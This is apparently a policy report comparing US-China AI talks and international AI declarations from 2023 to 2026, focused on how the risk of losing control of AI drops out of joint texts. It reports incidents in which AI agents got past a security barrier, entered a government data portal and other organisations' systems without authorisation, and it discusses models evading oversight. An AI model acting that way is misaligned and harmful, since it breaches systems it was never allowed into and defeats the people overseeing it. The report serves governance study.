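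Two cases that CCTV News described in October show why the threshold matters. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents was collecting Australian health data when a security barrier stopped it. The agent got around the barrier, entered a government health agency's data portal, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI apologised publicly in late September. China was not directly involved, but Chinese officials might well want to know that a widely used American system had broken into a government's computers without being told to. The September texts don't specify whether Washington would have to call Beijing about such a case.

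The other case was military. CCTV News, citing CNN, reported that an AI intelligence-analysis system had wrongly identified a merchant ship as carrying nuclear material. American forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer rechecked the report and found that an analyst had used a chatbot to help write it. If the ship had been Chinese and the boarding had gone ahead, a quick explanation might have prevented a crisis, but it is unclear which line the Americans would have used to give one. The treasury secretary leads the AI dialogue, while the two armed forces have agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". An accident with military AI could fall under either arrangement, or each set of officials could assume that the other was dealing with it.

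There is no provision for verification either. A government would have to trust the sender's description in any warning it received, and if it received none, it could not tell whether nothing had happened or its rival had kept quiet. Both sides have reasons to keep quiet, since an alert might expose a security flaw, reveal what an unreleased model can do, or embarrass a leading national company.

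Bessent described the next steps in a speech in New York on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two governments to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". The last phrase, which Bessent applied to AI as a whole, is close to what Xi had said in Washington.

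Exchanging methods would be a useful but modest step, since two laboratories can use the same test for dangerous biological knowledge without sharing their results. The dialogue also includes no commitment to slow AI development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out.

### Shenzhen: two accounts of one meeting

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. It was their third meeting that year. The next day Bessent told CNBC that an agreement on military AI was one of the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him.

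His descriptions of the agreement were not quite consistent. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target. Nobody has defined "major", but the last version would cover only the launch of a large operation, so a commander could order an attack and leave every later choice to machines.

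"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control". A person who has three seconds to approve a target that software has chosen is involved in the decision but may have no real control over it. In Lima, Biden and Xi used "control", but only about nuclear weapons. If Bessent is right, Trump and Xi widened the subject to military operations in general and accepted a looser standard.

China's account does not confirm any of this. The full Chinese-language readout, from the state news agency Xinhua, has one sentence on AI, in which Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The Chinese word for "safety", *anquan*, also means "security", so the sentence can cover anything from a faulty model to a cyberattack. The readout does not mention armed forces, weapons or military decisions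 in connection with AI.

The readout presents the sentence as Xi's view of what the two countries should do. The only result it describes as agreed by both sides is a plan of action for what they call a constructive relationship of strategic stability. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports the same plan in English.

According to the Chinese account, Trump called for closer cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence, in that order. Xi's sentence on AI was about danger, while Trump, as Chinese officials summarised him, mentioned it as an area for business.

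Bessent's account may be accurate despite China's silence, since readouts are selective and the position he described would suit Beijing reasonably well. China's ambassador had told the Security Council in September that humans should keep the final decision when armies use AI. Chinese officials may have left the point out because Xi and Trump discussed it only briefly, or to avoid committing China's forces to an American paraphrase. Still, both governments reported the Lima promise, while so far only the American one has reported the Shenzhen agreement.

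Trump was much clearer about what he opposed. At the leaders' meeting on the same day, he rejected global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) adds that he warned regulation could hamper innovation. His position is consistent with the deal on incidents, because a phone line between two capitals leaves each government free to do as it likes, whereas a global regulator might not. Trump's officials had made the same distinction at the United Nations.

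### Chips and copied models

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also cover data centres in other countries, where Chinese customers had been able to rent computing power they could not buy. Bessent said Nvidia's H200, which he called the company's second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence. He added that China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own chips, and that it was probably many years behind.

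Shortly beforehand, on 6 November, Chinese vice premier He Lifeng expressed "serious concern" over recent American restrictions in a video call with Bessent and the American trade representative, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026). Xinhua's account does not mention AI, although He Lifeng and Bessent lead the AI dialogue and its next exchange was due that month. It is only a few sentences long, so the omission may mean little, but it fits a relationship in which trade comes first.

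The governments also disagree about whether Chinese developers are stealing American models. In a memo before the Beijing summit in May, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to take frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). In September, about two weeks before Xi arrived in Washington, three American security agencies made a similar accusation against six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

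The September accusation was about distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The practice is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), reports that in talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

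These disputes make even modest cooperation on safety harder. To compare tests of advanced models, each side has to reveal something about how its models work and where they fail, and American officials would have to share this with a government whose companies they accuse of copying. The only limits on AI development in the relationship are those that Washington imposes on China, and Bessent says openly that American laboratories need to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chinese officials could therefore easily see an American proposal for joint limits as another way to preserve that lead.

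### The November exchange and the Miami summit

It is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place. Bessent had said in September that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks and how to communicate about incidents. EconoTimes still described the talks as due on 17 November. Two days later He Lifeng sat in on the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, and Bessent was in the city for it as well. The two men led the delegations and could have held a session on the sidelines.

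But neither the Chinese readout nor Reuters' report of Bessent's interview mentions a session. In September, China's commerce ministry had announced the New York session within four days. The two governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the exchange, held a session without publicising it, or missed the planned date.

Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expects trade to be the unfinished business there, mainly tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of the tariff truce. Neither government seems to have announced an AI item for Miami. The action plan on strategic stability could include one, but the governments have not published the plan or given a date for it.

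### Hopes and doubts

Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV News that he was pleased about the channel and understood it was already running. The programme called the step from an agreement in principle in May to a standing channel in September an important breakthrough. China's foreign ministry described the dialogue as an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), and plainly wanted it to continue. CCTV News belongs to the Chinese state, which had an interest in presenting the summit as a success, and nobody has published details that would confirm that the channel works.

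Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, gives a better argument for hope in the same programme. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent nuclear war because neither wanted one, even though they were rivals in almost everything else. He says no country wants AI to take over, so the same kind of cooperation should be possible. Bessent reasoned similarly about military AI when he said that keeping humans involved has "nothing to do with competition". On this view, the two governments can cooperate without trusting or liking each other if they recognise one outcome that would be bad for both.

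Hinton's argument is more convincing about governments' motives than about their behaviour. Neither government wants to lose control of AI, but each may think that its own systems are safe enough and that falling behind is the greater danger. Berkowitz notes that Trump's top priority in AI is winning the race against China. If Trump believes winning matters most, he will find it hard to justify a delay because of a risk he has often dismissed.

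Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the Washington summit produced no major breakthroughs but did set up working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. This seems about right. An official who already knows a counterpart in the other capital can ask a question during an emergency without first working out whom to call. That helps even if the two governments have different theories of AI risk and disagree over chips.

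Sceptics can point to the Biden administration, which also agreed to a dialogue on AI but held only one session before leaving office. The Trump administration took over a year to revive the idea and then placed it under trade negotiations, where a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt it. Bessent himself warned his audience in New York to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

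Sceptics can also point out that the difficult parts are still missing. A government can easily announce a channel, but to define an incident it must decide in advance which of its own companies' failures it will disclose to a rival. Two months after the summit, Washington and Beijing had not publicly done this. The optimists have good reasons to think that both governments want to avoid a misunderstanding, but on the evidence so far, the sceptics are right that neither has accepted a duty that would be awkward to carry out.

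## The texts compared, risk by risk

Between 2023 and 2026, governments mentioned unequal access to AI in more of their joint texts than any other risk. They mentioned loss of control in only three of the texts compared here, most recently in May 2024.

The table compares ten texts or groups of texts. "UN civilian" combines the American and Chinese resolutions of 2024. "UN military" covers the three votes of December 2025 on autonomous weapons, military AI and nuclear command. The Rio statement represents BRICS because it is the bloc's fullest text on AI. "Lima" and "Washington" refer to the agreements between the American and Chinese presidents.

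- – means that the signatories did not name the risk.
- N means that they named it.
- S means that they called it severe or catastrophic, or described consequences on that scale, such as accidental nuclear use.
- U means that they named it and undertook to do something about it themselves.
- SU means both.
- x means that the risk lies outside the text's subject.

| Risk | Hiroshima Code, 2023 | Bletchley, 2023 | UN civilian, 2024 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Lima, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | BRICS Rio, 2025 | UN military, 2025 | Delhi, 2026 | Washington, 2026 |
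|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse | N | SU | – | S | – | – | – | x | – | – |
| Cyberattack | N | SU | – | – | – | – | N | x | – | – |
| Loss of control | N | SU | – | S | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| AI in decisions on nuclear use | – | – | x | – | U | x | x | S | – | – |
| Autonomous weapons | – | – | x | – | – | x | x | S | – | – |
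| Disinformation | N | N | N | – | – | U | N | x | – | – |
| Discrimination and privacy | N | N | N | – | – | – | N | x | – | – |
| Jobs | – | – | N | – | – | N | N | x | N | – |
| Unequal access | – | N | U | U | – | N | U | x | N | – |
| Energy use | N | – | – | N | – | N | N | x | N | – |

### The hard cells

The Hiroshima Code's N for loss of control is generous, because the G7 named models that copy themselves but not the loss of control that might follow. Its N for energy use is also generous. The G7 left the environment out of its list of seven risks, but under a later heading it asked developers to manage "environmental and climate impacts".

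The Bletchley Declaration applies the word "catastrophic" to the most significant capabilities of frontier models in general, so it covers cyberattacks, biotechnology and "issues of control", but probably not disinformation, which frontier models might only "amplify". The cells for those first three risks are marked U because of a very weak undertaking, the signatories' resolve to cooperate on frontier risks and "as appropriate act".

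The ministers at Seoul were more specific about the dangers, but they only "plan" to identify thresholds, which is weaker than a commitment. They listed privacy among the principles of AI safety without describing its loss as a danger, so the privacy cell for Seoul is blank. On jobs, they wanted workers retrained as "confident users and developers of AI", which expresses a hope about productivity and doesn't name a risk. The governments at Paris and Delhi connected skills with changes in work, which only just counts as naming the risk.

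The BRICS leaders wrote of "significant threats" from fake content, so a more lenient reader could give them an S for disinformation. General references don't count. For example, in the New Delhi Declaration of September 2026, which the Shenzhen news site 深圳新闻网 (2026) published in Chinese, the BRICS leaders listed technological change among the major global challenges, next to climate change and migration, but that item does not name a risk from AI.

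Biden and Xi "affirmed" human control over the use of nuclear weapons. "Affirm" is normally weaker than "commit", but it counts as an undertaking here because they were describing what they themselves would do. The Washington column omits Trump and Xi's undertaking to set up a channel for AI incidents, because they named no risk and each row covers a risk. Shenzhen has no column because each government reported a different point and neither confirmed the other's.

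### Who agrees on what

Seven of the ten columns cover civilian texts that more than two governments negotiated. Six of these texts mention unequal access, five mention disinformation and five mention energy use. Agreement on access and energy looks fairly solid, since the United States, China and Russia all endorsed the Delhi declaration, which covers both, along with jobs. Agreement on disinformation is less secure, because the Trump administration has treated efforts against it as censorship.

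AI in decisions on nuclear use is the clearest case of the United States and China agreeing without the wider world. Their presidents have made a narrow promise on the subject, which no other country has joined. A majority in the UN General Assembly backed a broader resolution, but the United States, China and the other nuclear-armed states did not vote for it.

Warnings about AI incidents are also a bilateral matter so far. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that economic officials had discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats when they met in New York before the Washington summit. None of the summit declarations sets up a similar channel between governments. Misuse by terrorists and criminals may be another bilateral matter, because Bessent and China's UN ambassador both raised non-state actors in September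 2026. But they did so separately, and the last wording on misuse that both countries signed is in the Bletchley Declaration.

Only American allies and partners have named either of two risks in a civilian AI text: chemical or biological weapons, and models that copy themselves or evade oversight. The partners include India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which signed the statement at Seoul. China has signed no civilian text that names either risk in those terms.

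BRICS and other developing countries have raised most of the concerns about dependence on foreign technology, the extraction of data and the loss of cultural heritage.

Two risks fit none of these groupings. A large majority of countries, including most of the G7 and several BRICS members, backs talks on autonomous weapons, but the United States and Russia oppose them. Cyberattack is the only one of the security risks that appears in both the G7's Code and the BRICS statement. The blocs named it separately, but it would be the easiest danger for them to name together.

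### Loss of control, from Hiroshima to Shenzhen

In October 2023 the G7 asked developers to look for models that copy themselves or train other models, but did not elaborate. Two days later, according to the UK government's text, the signatories at Bletchley named a failure, "unintended issues of control", and attributed it partly to frontier models having capabilities that are "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". They also encouraged developers to be open about their plans to prevent "misuse and issues of control".

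The failure was missing from the American resolution at the UN in March 2024, although members encouraged human oversight.

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (May 2024) returned to the risk that a model might "evade" human oversight, in the plainest language governments have agreed on so far. It also names "the capacity for meaningful human oversight" as a safeguard against that risk. The ministers wanted more evidence about models with "highly advanced agentic capabilities", meaning models that can carry out long tasks on their own.

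After Seoul, governments still called for human control of AI but stopped warning that people could lose it. At Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi spoke of human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The BRICS leaders at Rio wanted "ultimate authority and oversight from humans" over civilian AI in general. The UN General Assembly called for human control of nuclear command systems in December 2025. In all three texts, governments called for human control without mentioning that an AI system might make it impossible. The Paris and Delhi signatories did not address loss of control at all.

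The United States and China had an opportunity to name loss of control again in September 2026. Before their delegations met in New York, the Center for American Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, urged them to have "a serious conversation" about people losing control of the most advanced models. It cited recent incidents with rogue AI and saw signs that the two sides might be open to such a conversation. Bessent did mention out-of-control agents in an interview, but the two presidents' lists of results refer only to "incidents". That word could cover a runaway agent, but it could equally mean an ordinary cyberattack.

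By the Shenzhen meeting in November, the two sides no longer used the same wording. Xi said that AI should always remain under human control. Bessent reported an agreement about military decisions only. According to AsiaOne, it required human involvement "and other safeguards", which he did not specify. Neither version includes the idea, accepted by the ministers at Seoul, that a model might tend to escape human oversight.

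### Four governments' records

The next table shows the positions of the United States, China, India and Russia on the same texts and in the two earlier votes on autonomous weapons. A dash means the text was not open to that government.

| Text | United States | China | India | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Code, 2023 | Agreed | – | – | – |
| Bletchley, 2023 | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed | Not present |
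| UN civilian, 2024 | Led one | Led one | Did not object | Did not object |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | Agreed | Attended, did not sign | Agreed | Not present |
| Lima, 2024 | Agreed | Agreed | – | – |
| Paris, 2025 | Refused | Agreed | Agreed | Did not sign |
| BRICS Rio, 2025 | – | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed |
| UN on autonomous weapons, 2023, 2024, 2025 | For, for, against | Abstained three times | Against, abstained, for | Against three times |
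| UN on military AI, 2025 | Against | For | For | Against |
| UN on nuclear command, 2025 | Against | Abstained | Abstained | Against |
| Delhi, 2026 | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed |
| Washington, 2026 | Agreed | Agreed | – | – |

The American record changes with the administration. Under Biden, the United States agreed to every text in the table that it was offered, including the three on loss of control. Under Trump, it refused the Paris statement, reversed its votes on autonomous weapons and military AI, and endorsed a Delhi declaration that does not mention risk. It still warns about misuse in texts written only with allies. In May 2026, the American delegation joined the other G7 digital ministers in naming help with chemical and biological capabilities as a danger.

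China tends to sign general warnings but not specific ones. It endorsed Bletchley's "issues of control" but not the Seoul ministers' account of how a model might evade oversight. On military AI, it likewise supported the vague Call to Action in The Hague in 2023 but neither of the more detailed texts that followed. China says more when it speaks alone or to Washington. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reported that a foreign ministry spokesman said the two countries needed to work together as leading AI powers. Little has come of this so far. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) called the results of the first round of talks "modest". The second round produced a channel whose rules are still unclear.

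India has signed almost every text offered to it. It is the only one of the four to have endorsed both the Seoul ministers' statement and the BRICS text, and it moved from opposing talks on autonomous weapons to apparently supporting them. When India led the drafting, at the AI summit in Delhi, the resulting text contained no risk language. An Indian signature therefore shows that India finds a phrase acceptable, but says little about whether India would have asked for it.

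Russia has never endorsed a text that calls an AI risk severe, but this is weaker evidence of its position because it was not at Bletchley or Seoul. Its votes are firmer evidence, since it opposed every resolution on military AI in the table. Russia seems to accept the principle of human control but reject most of the forums meant to apply it.

### Do more signatures mean milder language?

If every signatory can strike out a phrase, larger groups should produce milder texts. The table below tests this on the nine texts that governments adopted without a vote. Each text is scored on its gravest language: 0 if it names no risk, 1 if it names a risk, 2 if it describes a risk as severe and 3 if it describes one as catastrophic. The number of governments excludes the EU and other organisations.

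| Text | Governments | Gravest language | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 2026 | 2 | No risk named | 0 |
| Lima, 2024 | 2 | Nuclear use, with no judgement of scale | 1 |
| Hiroshima Code, 2023 | 7 | Weapons, self-replication, chain reactions | 1 |
| BRICS Rio, 2025 | 11 | "Significant threats" | 1 |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 | "Severe risks" | 2 |
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 | "Catastrophic" harm | 3 |
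| Paris, 2025 | About 60 | Risks to information integrity | 1 |
| Delhi, 2026 | 87 | Unequal access, energy use | 1 |
| UN civilian, 2024 | 193 | Disinformation, discrimination, accidents | 1 |

This evidence does not support the claim. The rank correlation between the number of governments behind a text and its score is about 0.3, on a scale from −1 (opposite orderings) to 1 (identical orderings), so texts from larger groups are, if anything, slightly graver. The gravest language comes from groups of 27 and 28 governments, in the middle of the table.

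The claim fits the summit series alone better. From Bletchley to Delhi, the number of governments roughly tripled and the language softened, with a correlation of about −0.7. (Counts for Paris vary, from 58 countries in Business Standard (2025) to as many as 61 elsewhere, but its rank stays the same.) But the larger summits were also the later ones. Ranking by date instead of size gives a correlation of about −0.9 for the four summits and about −0.6 for all nine texts. A text's date has therefore been a better guide to its language than its number of signatories. Nine texts and a four-point score are too little to settle the matter, but they make it hard to attribute the softer language entirely to group size.

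The exceptions include both small and large groups. The Washington text is the mildest, although it had only two parties, each with a complete veto. The G7's seven allies avoided the word "catastrophic", which a more varied group of 28 governments accepted two days later. The UN resolutions on autonomous weapons and nuclear command, which are not in the table, had 164 and 118 supporters, yet they describe consequences as grave as humanitarian crises and accidental nuclear use. Their sponsors could keep this language because they were willing to pass the resolutions by vote despite objections from great powers.

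### Other comparisons

Researchers have compared some of these texts before, using different methods. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024), a summary of a workshop at Google, compares the Hiroshima Code with the Bletchley Declaration. The researchers found the Code unusually specific about who should act and how, and thought Bletchley stood out for its attention to highly capable general-purpose models. They noted that the everyday issues listed at Bletchley, apart from deceptive content, had all appeared in earlier international agreements. The table here agrees with most of this but differs in one cell, because Christodorescu and colleagues give biological weapons as an example of the misuse described at Bletchley, whereas the signatories wrote only "biotechnology". Their comparison dates from May 2024, before it was clear that Bletchley's language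 would not last.

They also rated how strongly the domestic rules of the EU, China and the United States emphasize five kinds of risk, including misuse, illegal content and algorithmic harms, as low, medium or high. In their account, China's rules concentrate on controlling what AI systems publish, and the EU's on safety and fundamental rights. The American government was then most concerned with deceptive content and national security. These domestic priorities don't predict very well what the same governments sign abroad. China, for example, endorsed a warning about "catastrophic" harm.

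*Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) is a much larger study and covers forums that the table leaves out. It analyses 327 official documents from 2015 to 2024, issued by the Asia-Pacific forum APEC, the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN, the African Union and the G20. The researchers used a language model for the first round of coding, then checked the quotations, developed the themes by hand and mapped the links between them. All four forums gave priority to the same ten themes, which include the digital economy, gender equality, education, work and climate policy, but not misuse, loss of control or catastrophe.

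Turobov and colleagues see this as good news, arguing that governments with different institutions often pursue the same ends and can cooperate on practical problems without first agreeing on principles. Their result fits the rows on access, jobs and energy, where agreement is broadest. But a count of themes measures how often governments write about a subject, so a single sentence in one declaration, such as Bletchley's on catastrophic harm, would barely affect it. The table here records how serious governments say a risk is and which rivals signed, but it covers far fewer documents.

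AGORA, the database of AI policy documents, tags each text by subject. It tags the G7 Code with nine risk factors and fourteen governance strategies. The tags help readers find documents, but they do not distinguish risks that governments merely note from risks they promise to act on.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for agreements rather than texts governments have signed. The proposals concentrate on misuse and loss of control, and most would regulate models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The review leaves out labour markets, the environment and global inequality because the proposals do not directly apply to them. Those are almost exactly the risks on which the United States, China and Russia have all signed the same summit text.

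## Why loss of control disappears from joint texts

Governments mention losing control of AI when they write for their own officials and companies. China, the United States, the EU, India and Russia have all produced or backed a text that covers some version of the problem. Several did so within months of agreeing to an international text that left it out, so its absence from joint declarations is weak evidence that they think the danger isn't real.

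### What governments write at home

| Text | The problem | What the drafters ask for | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | Loss of human control over advanced AI | Final decisions by humans, and emergency shut-off mechanisms | Guidance |
| United States, AI Action Plan (2025) | Frontier systems that are hard to explain and predict | Federal research on control | Recommendations to agencies |
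| United States, White House Accord on Super Intelligence (2026) | Misalignment, and models that enter computer systems in unintended ways | Monitoring by companies, with internal and outside checks | Voluntary |
| EU, Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | People unable to direct, modify or shut down a model | Risk assessment, and no release if the risk is unacceptable | Voluntary, but a way to comply with binding law |
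| India, AI Governance Guidelines (2025) | Loss of control, as one of several kinds of risk | Human oversight | Guidance |
| Russia, AI Code of Ethics (2021) | Threats from self-improving and "general" AI | Cooperation among developers, and state control over use | Voluntary |

The Chinese framework is the most revealing of these, because China did not sign the Seoul ministers' account of how a model might evade oversight. Two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet regulator, released the framework in September 2025, with contributions from companies including Alibaba and Huawei. Loss of control comes first in a new appendix of principles, according to the Carnegie Endowment analysis *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). The drafters want humans to "retain the final decision-making authority" and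 suggest circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a Chinese explainer that the new version had brought existential risks into policy, including AI that develops uncontrollable behaviour.

The framework covers nearly thirty risks, and China's binding AI rules have mostly been about politically sensitive content. But guidance of this kind can quickly lead to formal standards. Ten days after the framework's release, the standards body responsible invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks.

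Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework is mainly for a domestic audience. The regulator released it during China's annual cybersecurity week. At the United Nations the following week, China presented a different document, a rather vague initiative to help other countries spread AI through their economies. Chinese officials were nonetheless open about their concerns about control. They published an official English translation of the framework and said it would help advance cooperation on AI safety "under multilateral mechanisms", as quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

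The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and that experts often cannot explain a model's output. The plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), recommends a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on the grounds that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The administration wanted better control so that it could use AI more, a goal it could hold whether or not it feared that a system might escape.

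The White House Accord comes closer to addressing loss of control. Trump and the heads of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it on 29 September 2026, four days after he and Xi agreed a list of summit results that named no AI risk. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, under the accord, companies should monitor their models' alignment during training and deployment, and make sure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. By then, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta had reported similar incidents.

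Under the accord, an internal team checks that these controls work, an independent outsider assesses them, and a board committee oversees both. None of this is legally required. Trump called the accord morally binding and said companies should police themselves, although the White House was considering making it law, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

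The EU is the most demanding. Its code requires developers of the most capable models to always assess four risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. India's guidelines used the phrase "loss of control" three months before the Delhi summit, but the Indian government did not use it in the declaration. The Russian code is weaker evidence, because companies drew it up with government support before the current generation of AI systems existed.

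### Two studies, two years apart

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements by officials, leading academics and company experts in both countries. Wasil and Durgin searched in Chinese for terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment", and searched American sources in a similar way. The paper includes 27 quotations, twelve of them Chinese, seven American and eight from joint statements.

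In February 2024, China's standards committee issued security requirements for generative AI that told companies to treat with caution any model able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify". Three months later, at the Seoul summit, China did not sign the ministers' statement on such models, although Beijing was evidently already familiar with the idea. Two other passages in the requirements are about illegal or politically unacceptable content, which fits the priorities that Sheehan and Singer found in Chinese law.

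Wasil and Durgin selected statements that acknowledged extreme risks, and they say they did not try to describe the debate about how likely those risks are. Their collection shows that influential people in both countries acknowledged such risks, but it cannot show how many did. They attribute worries about existential risk in China to an "influential minority" of scholars.

The August 2026 survey by Schwab and colleagues is more systematic and covers rules instead of opinions. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers reviewed official sources in twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including four BRICS members (Brazil, India, South Africa and the UAE). They looked for provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents, but excluded military and national security rules.

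Sixteen of the twenty had a provision in at least three of these areas, and eleven had one in all four, but only five had more than one in each. Three-quarters of the legally binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally requires developers to have their models evaluated.

Schwab and colleagues treated loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction as the two risks inherent in advanced general-purpose AI. But the prohibitions they found address a person's use of a system nearly four times as often as the system's capabilities. Such laws suit misuse but help less against a model that resists being shut down, because there may be no offender to punish and the harm may come before anyone enforces the law. Middle powers are also writing far more about risk than the Delhi declaration suggests, though they rarely place duties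 on the companies that build the models.

### Drafting, hosts and a change of president

Consensus drafting can be expected to remove phrases that governments understand differently and keep vaguer ones that everybody can accept. This is roughly why joint texts kept "human control" and dropped "loss of control". The domestic texts help explain the disagreement. Chinese texts focus on who makes the final decision, EU texts on whether anyone can still shut a model down, and the American plan on whether a system is predictable enough to use. All three governments can agree that humans should be in control, but to warn about losing control, they would first have to agree on what counts as losing it.

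Language makes agreement on loss of control harder, because two negotiators could approve the same words with quite different dangers in mind. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of "loss of control" for AI in Chinese writing. The ordinary Chinese term can mean that a machine no longer works as intended or that people have lost the ability to manage it. China's framework also uses the phrase for "loss of control over knowledge" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which is a warning about terrorists.

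Misuse is easier to agree on than loss of control because the culprit is usually a third party, whereas a joint warning about loss of control would be about American and Chinese companies. In May 2026, Bessent said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's article *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*.

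Consensus cannot be the whole explanation, though, since larger groups did not produce milder texts.

If the host's agenda matters most, the same governments should sign different things under different hosts. India did so when it endorsed the Seoul ministers' warning and then wrote a declaration without the word "risk". The American resolution at the United Nations also fits, if a sponsor counts as a host, because the United States wanted a text about development. For the summits and the UN, the host's agenda is the most convincing explanation of why drafts omitted loss of control. It does not explain why none of the governments that had signed at Seoul seems to have insisted on putting it back. The explanation can be tested again in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 and China chairs BRICS.

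The change of American administration does not fit the dates very well as an explanation. Governments last named loss of control jointly in May 2024, eight months before Trump returned to office. The UN resolution and the Lima statement, neither of which mentions it, came from the Biden administration. The United States also had no say in the BRICS statement at Rio.

Trump's officials have not avoided the subject at home either. In their Action Plan, they told the standards agency NIST to delete references to misinformation and climate change from its guidance on AI risk, but they also included a section on control. The change of president therefore explains the American retreat on disinformation much better than it explains the disappearance of loss of control from joint texts. In June 2026 the administration issued an executive order and a national security memorandum that Klare (2026),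 in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes as signs of a "more cautious, custodial stance".

The administration has been more consistent in opposing international authority over AI. In Delhi, Kratsios equated such authority with "bureaucracies and centralized control", Common Dreams reported. A government with that view has little reason to restore a warning that others might use to argue for a global regulator.

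### The fear of entrenching the leaders

Some governments suspect that safety rules would protect the leading companies. Limits on publishing powerful models, for example, would deprive poorer countries of models they can run and adapt themselves. This suspicion is likely to make governments resist duties and limits more than general warnings.

The record on open models fits this pattern. At Rio in July 2025, the BRICS leaders praised open models and did not mention that criminals could use them. Two months later, the Chinese framework warned that open models would make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative discussion in China of the risks of open-weight models. China endorsed a text that presented openness as good for safety when it already knew of the danger or was about to describe it in writing. As a leading supplier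 of open models, it also had a commercial reason to leave out the risk.

The same explanation fits the missing warnings about loss of control less well. The warning at Bletchley required no tests and restricted no models, and several countries without a leading frontier developer accepted the more detailed warning at Seoul. A government might still object to a warning that imposes nothing because it expects rules to follow, much as the United States objected to a three-day meeting on military AI.

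### The objection from developing countries

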